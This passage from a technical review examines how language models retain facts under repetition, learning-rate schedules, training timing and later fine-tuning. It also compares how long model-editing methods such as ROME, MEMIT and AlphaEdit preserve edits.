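One possible reason that repeated statements do more damage is the larger weight change noted earlier. If each of 24 training steps changed the score of an unrelated answer by 0.1, the total change would be 2.4 if every step went in the same direction, but typically only about 0.5 if the directions were random. Steps on a repeated sentence usually shrink as the model learns it, so the real difference would be smaller, but similar steps still add up more than dissimilar ones.

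The wrong answers also suggest that the model failed at least partly because later facts interfered with earlier ones. After the twentieth repeated fact, O'Neill and colleagues collected 327 wrong answers about the facts for which the model failed every question, and 225 of them (68.8 percent) contained content from a fact the model had learned later. Traces of the older facts still seem to have remained, since the model kept a median of 69 percent of the gain in log-probability for the original statements.

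The remaining gain in log-probability is weaker evidence of retention than it may appear, because training on a series of odd factual statements could make the model more likely to produce such statements in general, including the original one. Comparing the original statements with similar ones the model never trained on would show how much of the remaining gain is specific to each fact.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism that could produce this combination of failure and remaining traces in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from group B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, then partly recovered as the model learned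 them, even though group A never appeared again. After that, recall of group A slowly declined.

The collapse occurs because questions of the same kind have similar internal representations. A question about one person's hometown resembles a question about anyone else's, so training on the new people also changes how the model represents the old ones. To a first approximation:

rate of change of an old fact's representation = −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

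Here α is how much the representations have in common, and the error signal is the gradient that training uses to correct each new answer. If all the new answers come from the same list, their error signals share a direction, and the whole set of old facts shifts toward that list. If the answers come from both lists, much of this shift cancels out. In that version of the experiment, the model still forgot both groups, but slowly rather than in a sudden collapse.

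When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about 1 billion weights. Removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size did not help.

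Repeated statements could cause the same kind of shift. Each training step on one sentence raises the probability of the same few words, which may then appear in answers to other questions. Varied examples have different questions and answers, so their effects on other facts would accumulate less. This would explain why the later facts matter so much, why their content appears in wrong answers, and why the original statements keep much of their log-probability. But Palit and colleagues varied the answers to many facts, not the wording of one fact, so this remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by removing the largest direction from the updates for repeated statements and checking whether the earlier facts return.

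A related calculation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives both the old fact and the later training a role. It treats facts as entries in a shared lookup table with imperfectly separated keys. The probability of forgetting an old fact falls as this quantity rises:

m / (η √(S / d))

The margin m is the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, and η is the learning rate. S is the accumulated overlap between the old fact's key and the new ones, and d is the number of dimensions available to keep keys apart. In the accompanying experiments, overlap in the original model correctly ranked four conditions by how much the model forgot. The formula implies that a fact with a larger margin should last longer, so O'Neill and colleagues' result may mean that varied examples made the first fact easier to use without increasing its margin.

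But reducing overlap between updates is not always enough. O'Neill and colleagues tried a version of LoRA that pushes each new adapter to read from different directions than earlier adapters. This cut the measured overlap by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required applying or combining earlier facts was 46.7 percent, compared with 44.4 percent without the restriction. The overlap was already below 1 percent of its maximum, so there was little to remove.

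Broader damage to the model also contributed to the failures. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a set of 100 mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. Its ability to use a new fact supplied in the prompt also fell, from 83.3 to 73.9 percent. When O'Neill and colleagues put the facts it had trained on into the prompt, it applied or combined them correctly 77.4 percent of the time. The model could therefore still use many facts it could not recall unaided. These results come from training with varied examples and don't measure how much general ability the model lost with repeated statements.

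### When rewording helps

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied rewording with more complex material. They used 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in OLMo 2's pretraining data. They added the documents to 100 consecutive training batches and filled the rest of each batch with general text. One condition repeated the original documents, and another alternated between each original and nine paraphrases. Both conditions used the same number of tokens about the documents.

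Paraphrases helped models with 7 billion parameters or more when batches were small, but slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on repeated copies of the original text, with 64 sequences per batch, its performance on questions requiring inference improved for about 20 exposures, then fell sharply as the model overfitted. With paraphrases, its performance kept improving until about 40 exposures.

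The advantage of paraphrases shrank as batches grew. At 256 sequences per batch, repeating the original text worked almost as well as paraphrasing on inference questions, and better on direct factual questions in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. When Lee and colleagues resumed OLMo 2's pretraining with its original data and learning-rate schedule and 1,024 sequences per batch, paraphrases gave no consistent benefit.

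They suggest that large batches help because they contain more general text, which limits overfitting much as rewording does. This could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of about 49,000 tokens and found a large benefit, while Chang and colleagues used batches of about 4.2 million tokens and found a much smaller one. O'Neill and colleagues trained on one example at a time, without mixing in general text, so repetition should be especially harmful in their setup. The number of exposures may also matter, since the inserted passages in the pretraining study appeared only ten times, well short of the point where repetition started to cause harm here.

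Batch size does not explain every difference, though. When Chang and colleagues used smaller batches, rewording no longer slowed the loss of memorized passages, although the newer result from Lee and colleagues might suggest that it would help more. The two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues tested what the models knew at the end of training on the documents, not how quickly they forgot it. Their results therefore help predict when rewording improves learning, but provide little evidence about when it makes a fact last.

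Lee and colleagues also found that explaining the same material in a different way was more useful than paraphrasing it. They had a language model turn the documents into blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages, which they call auxiliary views. In the test that resumed OLMo 2's pretraining, multiple-choice accuracy for the 7-billion-weight model was:

| Text added to training | Direct factual questions | Inference questions |
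|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Repeated originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The auxiliary views improved factual accuracy even though they contained the exact answer phrases less than a third as often as the originals. A model trained only on these views was better at recognizing the right answer than one trained on the originals, but it gave the exact phrases a lower log-probability, so it was less likely to reproduce the document's wording.

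The quality of the language model that wrote the auxiliary views mattered little. Lee and colleagues compared eleven model configurations, and the one with the least knowledge of the subjects produced the most useful views. Human-written explanations also helped larger models, but that test covered only two documents. Auxiliary views helped the 1-billion-parameter model only a little.

Unlike in the twenty-fact experiment, paraphrases changed the feed-forward weights the most and repeated originals the least, with the mixture that included auxiliary views in between. Repetition therefore does not always change the weights more than varied text does. The general text in each batch may have limited the effect of repetition here. Isolating the effect of wording on retention would require comparing repeated and varied facts after weight changes of the same size.

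## When in training a fact is seen

Right after training, a model recalls text from the end of the run better because it has had little time to forget it. But if developers later train the model on something else, it may better retain material it first saw early in the run. These two effects are easy to confuse because a text's position also determines the learning rate at which the model learns it and how much training follows.

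### Text inserted in one part of pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added book passages, invented biographies, benchmark questions and other short texts to an ordinary web corpus, repeating some up to 256 times. They pretrained six models, each with 1 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. The added texts appeared only in the first or second half of training for two models, and in only one quarter for the other four.

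The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. Checkpoints saved during training show that a model can learn such texts and then forget them once they stop appearing. The model trained on them only in the last quarter could reproduce more of them than a model trained on them throughout the run.

The first and last quarters make a fair comparison because the texts recurred equally often in both. The comparison with the full run is less clean because a text repeated 256 times appeared about every 47 steps in a single quarter but about every 188 steps over the whole run. Denser repetition may therefore have helped, along with recency. Wei and colleagues, who were interested in privacy, recommend placing sensitive data early in training, so a developer who wants a fact to last would place it late.

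### A loss that the final model does not show

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports a more detailed experiment that at first seems to contradict this. The researchers reran the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 steps while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They compared this run with the developers' own, which had the same starting point and otherwise the same data.

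They measured the effect of an exposure as a difference between two differences:

effect = [ℓ_rerun(seen) − ℓ_original(seen)] − [ℓ_rerun(unseen) − ℓ_original(unseen)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of a document's tokens. The second bracket removes gains that come from training on similar documents. Scientific papers left out of the rerun still gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from being included.

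The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and was new to the model. At the end of the run, a single exposure had raised the log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, making each token about 2 percent more likely. This gain hardly depended on when the document had appeared. If we looked only at the final model, it would seem to have forgotten almost nothing over tens of billions of tokens.

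In checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, a document's effect was close to zero until the document appeared in training, then jumped and faded. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 68 percent of the peak remained, falling to 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000 steps and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. The true losses were probably larger, because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 steps after the exposure, when some of the gain had already faded.

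The final model doesn't show this loss because early documents made a much stronger impression to begin with:

| | Seen before step 4,000 | Seen after step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average learning rate, as a share of its starting value | about 91% | about 9% |
| Peak effect per token | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Share of the peak left at the end | 21% | 82% |
| Effect left at the end | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The first row follows from the straight-line schedule if the documents are evenly spread, and the last row multiplies the two above it. The early documents gained about four times as much as the late ones but kept about a quarter as large a share of that gain, so both groups finished at the same level. This balance depends on the schedule. In Hubble, the learning rate falls along a curve to a tenth of its peak and is still at about a quarter of the peak when the last quarter of training begins. The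 late texts therefore had a better chance of being learned, which may be one reason they finished at a higher level than the early ones.

The two studies also measured different things. The OLMo 2 experiment measured token probabilities, and a 2 percent change is much too small for a model to recall a name it has seen once. Hubble tested whether models could pick out or reproduce texts, many of which they had seen repeatedly. Repetition brings the two results somewhat closer, because gains in the OLMo 2 experiment added up despite fading. Papers inserted 32 times gained 0.73 per token, about 31 times as much as papers inserted once and enough to double the probability of each token.

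### What the learning rate does

A higher learning rate produces larger weight changes, so the model usually learns more from a fact when it sees it. But every later step also changes the weights by an amount that depends on its learning rate, and can disturb what the model has learned. How much of a fact survives should therefore depend on the sum of the learning rates over all later steps.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, tested this idea in a model with about 4 billion weights that they trained as a search engine. Given a query, the model produces a two-token code for one of 201 million web pages. The link between a query and its page is much like a fact that the model has to memorize. For a pair that the model sees at step t of a run with T steps, they define the cumulative learning rate as:

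Λ = ηₜ₊₁ + ηₜ₊₂ + … + η_T

Here η is the learning rate at each step. In their schedule, it rises to a peak of 0.0001, stays there for most of the run, and falls to a tenth of the peak in a final stretch called the decay window.

After the first round of training on all 201 million pages, the model still had the right page among its top ten answers if Λ since the last exposure was below about 0.29. It had forgotten roughly half of the pairs at 0.42 and nearly all of them above 0.56. At the peak learning rate, those values correspond to 2,900, 4,200 and 5,600 steps.

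Pairs last through more steps of training when the learning rate is lower. In a later round, some pairs appeared near the start of the decay window, with about 5,900 steps left. At the peak rate, that much training would have given a Λ of 0.59, enough to erase them. Because the rate was falling, Λ was only about 0.30, and at the end the model ranked the right page first for 88 percent of these pairs, as often as for pairs it saw later.

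The following example applies these limits to an invented run of 20,000 steps. The learning rate stays at 0.0001 for 15,000 steps and then falls linearly to 0.00001.

| Step at which the fact appears | Learning rate, as a share of the peak | Λ afterward | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 1.28 | Learned, then forgotten |
| 12,000 | 100% | 0.58 | Learned, then mostly forgotten |
| 15,000 | 100% | 0.28 | Learned and kept |
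| 17,000 | 64% | 0.11 | Learned and kept |
| 19,500 | 19% | 0.01 | Hardly learned |

The last row comes from another experiment by Xu and colleagues, who trained two versions of the model on the same examples in the same order but with different schedules. They then looked at pairs with almost equal Λ (0.45 and 0.44). One version had seen these pairs at 79 percent of the peak rate, and its accuracy on them rose by 6.2 percentage points. The other had seen them at 35 percent of the peak and gained only 0.3 points. The model learned almost nothing from exposures at or below 20 percent of the peak. Xu and colleagues recommend presenting important pairs late, but while the rate is still at least a quarter of its peak.

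The same arithmetic helps explain the earlier results. In the OLMo 2 run, the steps after step 20,000 made up 16 percent of all steps but accounted for less than 3 percent of the total learning rate. On Hubble's schedule, about 60 percent of the total learning rate remained after the first quarter of training, and about 7 percent remained at the start of the last quarter.

The benefit of the decay window was less consistent when Xu and colleagues measured it directly. In one round, the model ranked the right page first for 45.3 percent of the pairs it had seen once inside the window, compared with 30.0 percent of the pairs it had seen once before the window. Chance determined where these pairs fell, so the comparison is fair. But when the researchers sampled pairs according to how often people clicked on them, the difference shrank to 1.8 points, which could be noise. The difference disappeared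 in the next round, where the decay took up 74 percent of the run. With a decay that long, a lot of training can still follow a pair seen inside the window.

Xu and colleagues also changed the batch size and adjusted the learning rate in proportion. In their smallest model, 67 to 72 percent of the gain survived the same increase in Λ, whether the batch was half or four times its usual size. Retention depended on the learning rate summed over steps, not on how many examples each step contained. This fits the small-batch results of Chang and colleagues, where forgetting sped up greatly per token but much less per step.

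The number of other facts the model had to learn mattered surprisingly little. Among pairs followed by the same amount of training, increasing the number of pages from 8 million to 32 million did not reduce what the model retained about the first half of a page's code. This suggests that forgetting was caused by later updates rather than by limited capacity, the explanation Gu and colleagues proposed for much smaller models.

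### Timing without a changing learning rate

Xu and colleagues trained without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Gao and colleagues studied how weight decay changes the effect of timing in a small network that had to learn which of eight labels belonged to each of 512 inputs. They gave some of the inputs 55,512 extra training examples and placed these early in the run, evenly throughout it, or late. Each input appeared the same number of times under all three schedules.

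With weight decay removing 1.2 percent of each weight per step, the average probability of the correct label at the end was:

| Placement of the extra examples | Inputs with extra examples | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Even | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Late | 0.72 | 0.14 |

Late practice worked best for the inputs that received it but harmed performance on the others. The network gave the correct label a probability of at least one half for 46.5 percent of the other inputs when the practice came early, and for none of them when it came late. Spreading the examples evenly worked slightly less well for the practiced inputs but avoided most of the harm to the others.

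Without weight decay, late placement beat early placement by only 0.02. Timing may still matter without weight decay, since Xu and colleagues found plenty of forgetting in its absence. In the small network, the favored inputs kept appearing in the ordinary training data after the extra examples ended, which refreshed them. Weight decay is also far weaker in language models. At the peak of Hubble's schedule, it would remove about 0.004 percent of each weight per step.

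### Early exposure before later fine-tuning

The experiments so far favor late exposure, but they test recall at the end of the same run. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested what happens after another stage of training. They pretrained a model with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then post-trained it on a smaller collection of either text about music or examples of following instructions. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry text, and measured how well it still predicted the post-training material. In some runs, they also mixed some or all of that material into pretraining, where each example appeared no more than once.

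In the first experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the post-training settings the same and trained each model on the music text until it stopped improving. They then gave every model the same chemistry training at the same learning rate. Just after post-training, the models performed almost equally well on music text, regardless of how much they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

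The models with early exposure had also seen the music text more often, so the second experiment limited every model to one pass through the text, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of the text into pretraining made the model worse at predicting music text just after post-training but better after the chemistry training. Using the text in both stages gave the best results.

The first experiment produces models that start the chemistry stage with nearly equal performance but have seen different amounts of music text. The second equalizes the amount of text, but the models no longer start with equal performance. In both, the early copies of the music text are mixed with web text and the later ones are not, so some of the benefit could come from the mixing rather than the timing. Adding the music text only near the end of pretraining, still mixed with web text, would help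 separate the two effects.

Feng and colleagues present the benefit of early exposure mainly as a better trade-off between learning the new material and keeping the old, so it cannot be summarized in a single number. With the 135-million-weight model, early exposure improved this trade-off in all four combinations of post-training and fine-tuning data. With a 1-billion-weight model, it helped when the post-training data was music text or a recent collection of varied instructions. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, it did not noticeably change how well the model retained the instructions, but the model did keep more of its ability to predict web text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during post-training, gave a further benefit at both sizes.

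The music experiments measured how well a model predicted music text it had not trained on, which reflects its general knowledge of the subject. The instruction experiments measured something closer to a skill. A model could do well on either without remembering any particular statement, so neither tested individual facts.

This also helps reconcile the study with Hubble. Hubble's early texts were not repeated later in training, and the model forgot them. In Feng and colleagues' first experiment, every model later trained intensively on the music text, and early exposure made what it learned then last longer. Seeing a fact early in training may be useful mainly as preparation for training on it again later.

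### Why early exposure might help

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple two-layer network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights:

s = a · b

Training changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so if both are zero, neither can grow. Pretraining on web text alone leaves the features specific to music at zero, so post-training has to adjust features that other subjects also use. Chemistry training then shifts those shared features in another direction, and the model gets worse at music.

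If pretraining includes some music text, the music-specific features start to develop, and post-training can build on them. In the simplified network, chemistry text doesn't activate these features, so training on it doesn't change them. The amount of early music text can be small if the features are important enough for predicting it.

This protection depends on the later training using different features, which is plausible for music and chemistry but less so for two facts of the same kind. Palit and colleagues found that learning new people's hometowns disrupted old ones because the questions had similar representations. Features in a real network are also rarely exactly zero, so a late start probably slows their growth but doesn't prevent it.

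### Familiar examples in a larger model

Feng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo 2 7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They took a version that its developers had fine-tuned on instructions, trained it further on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of the instruction examples. As a stand-in for early exposure, they used the base model's loss on each example, where a low loss means that model already predicted the text well.

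The model forgot familiar examples less than unfamiliar ones. Among examples that it predicted equally well just before the chemistry training, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much. The pattern also held within individual sources of instruction data.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because instruction training had improved the loss more on the unfamiliar examples, which left more improvement to undo. Suppose that two examples both have a loss of 1.0 after instruction training, but one started at 1.2 and the other at 1.8. If the chemistry training undoes a quarter of each improvement, the first loss rises by 0.05 and the second by 0.20. The second rise is four times as large, even though the model has forgotten the same share of each gain. A text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, whether or not the model has seen anything like it. Measuring the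 share of each gain that survived, as Chang and colleagues did, would deal with the first problem.

### When a new schedule begins

Pretraining normally ends at a low learning rate, which protects what the model learned shortly before until the next stage raises the rate again. Xu and colleagues saw this when training their search model in rounds that each began at the peak rate. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points at the start of one round and 3.6 at the start of the next before it recovered. They recommend not returning to a high rate where possible.

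How well a model retains a fact added by fine-tuning depends on the length and learning rate of the next training stage. By Xu and colleagues' measure, their model would forget roughly half its pairs after 4,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, or after 42,000 steps at 0.00001. These numbers would differ for other models and kinds of facts.

A new training stage can leave most of an earlier effect intact. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 89 percent of the average effect of a single exposure remained after the full official post-training. But the effects of individual documents changed considerably, with a correlation of only 0.32 between their values before and after post-training. A stable average can therefore hide losses for some documents and gains for others.

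Pretraining facts go through the same later stages, but the common ones have been seen many times and have already lasted through a long stretch of training at high learning rates. A fact learned late has usually had neither advantage. Teaching it at a lower learning rate would disturb older knowledge less, but the model might then barely learn it. Teaching several new facts one after another, each with its own schedule, exposes the first fact to a new rise in the learning rate for every fact that follows. Mixing them into one run would let them share a single decay phase, and each could then appear again shortly before the learning rate becomes too low to teach anything.

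## Edited facts and pretraining facts put through the same later training

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of fact is to put both in one model and then train that model on something else. Wen and Zhang did this with GPT-2 XL, using facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true statement with a false alternative. They kept only facts for which the model gave the correct answer a probability at least 0.1 higher than the next most likely answer. They then edited the model to replace 50 of these facts with their false alternatives and left another 100 unedited.

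At the start, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.407 in the group to be edited and 0.409 in the untouched group. The groups shared no subjects, relations or objects, so an edit could not directly contradict an untouched fact.

The researchers compared four editing methods. ROME changed one matrix in layer 6, and a simple form of fine-tuning changed one matrix in layer 1. MEMIT changed layers 3 to 8 and edited ten facts at a time, while the other methods edited one fact per copy of the model. MALMEN, which trains a separate network to turn ordinary fine-tuning gradients into more precise weight changes, changed the last six of the model's 48 layers.

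Each edited model then went through one of four kinds of further training:

| Training | Data | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60,000 passages | Loss below 3.1 |
| Structured facts | 3,000 true CounterFact statements the original model got wrong | Accuracy above 70% |
| Classification | 25,000 film reviews, labeled positive or negative | Accuracy above 95% |
| Instructions | 10,000 questions with answers | Loss below a set level |

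Each model trained until it reached a set level of performance, so all of them learned roughly the same amount, even if some needed more steps. Wen and Zhang filtered all four datasets as they did in the Windows Mobile example, so an edited fact could fade without the model reading anything that contradicted it.

### Which edits lasted

Retention of the untouched facts fell from 100 percent to about 80 percent as soon as the researchers edited the model, then stayed there through all four kinds of later training. Retention of the edited facts also started at 100 percent, but mostly fell further than that of the untouched facts. Facts added with ROME and MEMIT had the lowest retention after training on web text, classification and instructions, with MEMIT lower than ROME.

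Facts edited with MALMEN were an exception, lasting about as well as untouched ones after those three kinds of training but not after training on structured facts, where ROME had the best retention of any editing method. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the sentence format used in the edit, so training on other statements in that format does less damage.

The researchers repeated the instruction training on Llama3-8B, a newer and larger model, with 100,000 examples:

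| Retention after instruction training | ROME | Single-layer fine-tuning | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Untouched facts | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

With only 50 edited facts, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The gaps for ROME and single-layer fine-tuning are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Wen and Zhang point out that the losses behind the near tie for MALMEN happened at different times. The edited facts lost 18.5 points during the later training, while the untouched facts lost about that much when the model was edited and then held steady. When the researchers trained a model without editing it first, its pretraining facts ended at a similar level. About a fifth of these facts may have been so weak that whichever change came first erased them.

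That would make the comparison somewhat unfair, because the weakest pretraining facts were already gone when the later training began. We can correct for this by measuring the untouched facts' losses from before the edit. Measured this way, the untouched facts in Llama3-8B lost 17.6 points in total, while the facts edited with ROME lost 62.6. The correction leaves most of the gap for ROME but eliminates the gap for MALMEN.

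### From "Apple" to "Intel"

In the Windows Mobile example, most of the edit's lead disappeared in less than half a pass through the web text. These are the probabilities of the two leading answers while GPT-2 XL trained on web text after a ROME edit:

| Passes through the web text | "Apple" | "Intel" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (just after the edit) | 0.992 | 0.001 or less |
| 0.4 | 0.297 | 0.179 |
| 0.8 | 0.126 | 0.183 |
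| 1.2 | 0.049 | 0.170 |
| 1.6 | Below 0.106 | 0.254 |
| 2.0 | Below 0.08 | 0.247 |

After the edit, the original answer, "Microsoft", fell below 0.001 probability and never returned to the top three. This fact was weaker than most, since "Microsoft" had originally led "Nokia" by only 0.057, less than the margin required for the main test. But on average across all 50 edits, the edited answer also quickly lost probability to other answers of the same type, and the original answer stayed unlikely. Recovering an original answer usually takes deliberate effort.

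At 256 passages per step, 1.2 passes through the data take about 280 steps, and the learning rates over those steps add up to at most 0.014. The search model that Xu and colleagues studied had forgotten half of its pairs when its learning rates added up to about 0.42, roughly 30 times as much. The two models and tasks are very different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but this edit was fragile even compared with other facts learned late.

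Just after editing, the model also assigned the edited facts' answers a higher average probability, above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the untouched facts. This was largely because the editing procedure kept adjusting the weights until the error on a single prompt was very small. For single-layer fine-tuning, the target was a loss of 0.01, which is a probability of 99 percent.

A high probability shows how strongly the model favors an answer now, but not how easily later training can change it. Just after the edit, "Apple" was at least 990 times as likely as "Intel", but after 0.4 passes it was only 1.7 times as likely. According to the forgetting formula discussed earlier, a large lead protects a fact only against disturbances up to a certain size, so the disturbance here must have been much larger.

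This may be because a ROME edit depends entirely on how one matrix responds to one internal pattern. The edit weakens as soon as later training changes that pattern or how later layers use the matrix's output. If a pretraining fact is spread over many layers, a change to one of them should weaken it less.

### Freezing layers

In one experiment, Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers above a cutoff of 10, 20, 30 or 40. The edited facts lasted longer as the cutoff rose. When the researchers trained only the layers above 40, the edited facts lasted as well as the unedited facts, which lasted about equally well at every cutoff.

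The edited matrix was frozen in all of these runs, so the losses at lower cutoffs must have come from changes to the later layers that use its output. This may also help explain MALMEN's good results, since its edits are in the last six layers and have little of the network above them. But MALMEN also computes its edits differently, so their position may not be the reason.

In another experiment, the researchers edited layer 10 and then trained a block of five layers at a time. Edited facts lasted worst when the block was centered on layer 10 and better when it was farther away. Unedited facts lasted about equally well wherever the block was.

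Freezing most of the network to protect an edit makes later training harder. Models with fewer trainable layers needed more passes to reach the same performance, and a model with edits in many layers would have few left to train. The extra passes do make the result more convincing, since the edits survived longer training.

### A wider range of models and methods

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later fine-tuning. Their results show how much the durability of edits varies, though they did not compare edited facts with a matched group of pretraining facts. The table below gives the share of successful edits on zsRE, a set of factual questions, for models with 1,000 edits. The later training used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that test commonsense reasoning.

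| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| Llama2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Full fine-tuning removed almost none of GPT-J's edits but most of Llama2's. In GPT-2 XL, it removed most of AlphaEdit's changes and left MEMIT's intact. LoRA removed fewer edits than full fine-tuning did in Llama2 but more in GPT-J. Some of this variation may reflect how much each run changed the model, because Cheng and colleagues, unlike Wen and Zhang, did not train every model to a common standard.

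The success rate also fell further when the model had more edits. With MEMIT on GPT-J, LoRA reduced it by about 10 points when the model had 100 edits and by 30 points when it had 10,000. The subject of the later training may also matter. For GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, 75.6 percent of the edits succeeded after training on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents, compared with 89.9 percent after the commonsense questions. Both runs used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

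Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it writes its changes in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, where later training can disturb them. But this explains the fragility only if the commonsense questions use the same directions as the edits. Training changes weights only in directions that affect its loss, so it should mostly leave alone the directions that the new task doesn't use.

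### Counting the edits that flip

An overall success rate can hide changes in both directions, because fine-tuning makes some failed edits start working. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report an edit flip ratio:

edit flip ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning but failed after it / edits that worked before fine-tuning

Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. If fine-tuning breaks 20 of them and makes 5 of the other 10 work, the success rate falls by 15 points, from 90 to 75 percent. The flip ratio is 20/90, or 22 percent. The flip ratio cannot be smaller than the drop in the success rate, because each point of that drop requires at least one edit in a hundred to stop working.

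The paper's figures often break this rule. Its most prominent result is that 25.27 percent of successful edits flipped in GPT-J after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA training. But the success rate fell from 89.81 to 49.97 percent, so at least 44 percent of the successful edits should have flipped. In the matching DoRA run, the success rate fell by 66 points, but the reported flip ratio was zero.

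One possible reason the success rates and flip ratios disagree is that the success rate gives partial credit for longer answers. The paper reports a score of 99.07 percent for MEMIT on GPT-J with 100 edits, which is impossible if every edit either passes or fails. But partial credit can't easily explain a flip ratio of zero alongside a 66-point drop, so the figures probably contain errors as well. The success rates are a better guide to the broad pattern than the flip ratios.

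A similar problem affects the paper's most surprising claim, that training only some layers removes more edits than training all of them. For Llama2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, the reported success rate was 57.8 percent after training only the edited layers, 60.3 percent after training only the others, and 90.55 percent after training all layers. But in the main results, 90.55 percent is the figure for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, and the figure for Llama2 is 56.9 percent. If the researchers copied the wrong figure, training only some layers removed no more edits than training all of them.

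Either way, freezing the edited layers did not preserve the edits. This agrees with Wen and Zhang's finding that changes elsewhere in the network can damage an edit. They got their best results by also freezing most of the layers above the edit.

In the same Llama2 test, true facts about similar subjects held up much better. CounterFact measures whether the model still prefers the correct answer for these neighboring facts, and this score rose from 72.4 to 79.5 percent after the edited layers were fine-tuned. The fine-tuning may have undone some of the damage the edits caused to these facts. The researchers didn't match the edited and neighboring facts for confidence, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison in GPT-2 XL.

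### What replaces an erased edit

When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model may return to its original answer or give one that is neither the original nor the edited answer. One edit changed the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Another edit changed the country linked to the television series *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again. A model edited to answer "Lecanorales" when asked which family the lichen group Ramalinaceae belongs to went back to repeating "Ramalinaceae" from the question after fine-tuning.

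Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits last better when the new answer is a common word, such as "English", "Islam" or "piano". They picked these examples by hand and do not report how often each pattern occurred. "Poland" and "Philadelphia" are not rare words either, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Wen and Zhang's averages are stronger evidence that a related word usually replaces an erased edit.

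Fine-tuning changed the models' internal activations much more than editing did and affected more layers. Edits that survived fine-tuning had also changed the activations more than edits that it erased. This could mean that a stronger edit lasts longer even when its answer looks no more probable, but Cheng and colleagues compared only 20 examples of each kind.

### When later training damages pretraining facts

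The stable 80 percent in Wen and Zhang's experiment does not mean that pretraining facts survive all later training. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical and biological terms and their official codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (a loss of coordination). They tracked when the model first gave each correct code and when it first got wrong a code it had known before.

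They also looked for latent knowledge, meaning facts the model partly knows but doesn't normally state. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term with some randomness and counted a fact as latent if at least one was correct. The model learned codes for medical symptoms in an average of 2.9 passes through the data when it had latent knowledge of them and 11.4 when it didn't.

This difference persisted when the researchers accounted for how common the terms and codes were. The hazard ratio for learning a new fact was 2.7 for latent knowledge, meaning that at any point in training, the model was on average 2.7 times as likely to learn a fact it hadn't yet learned if it had latent knowledge of that fact.

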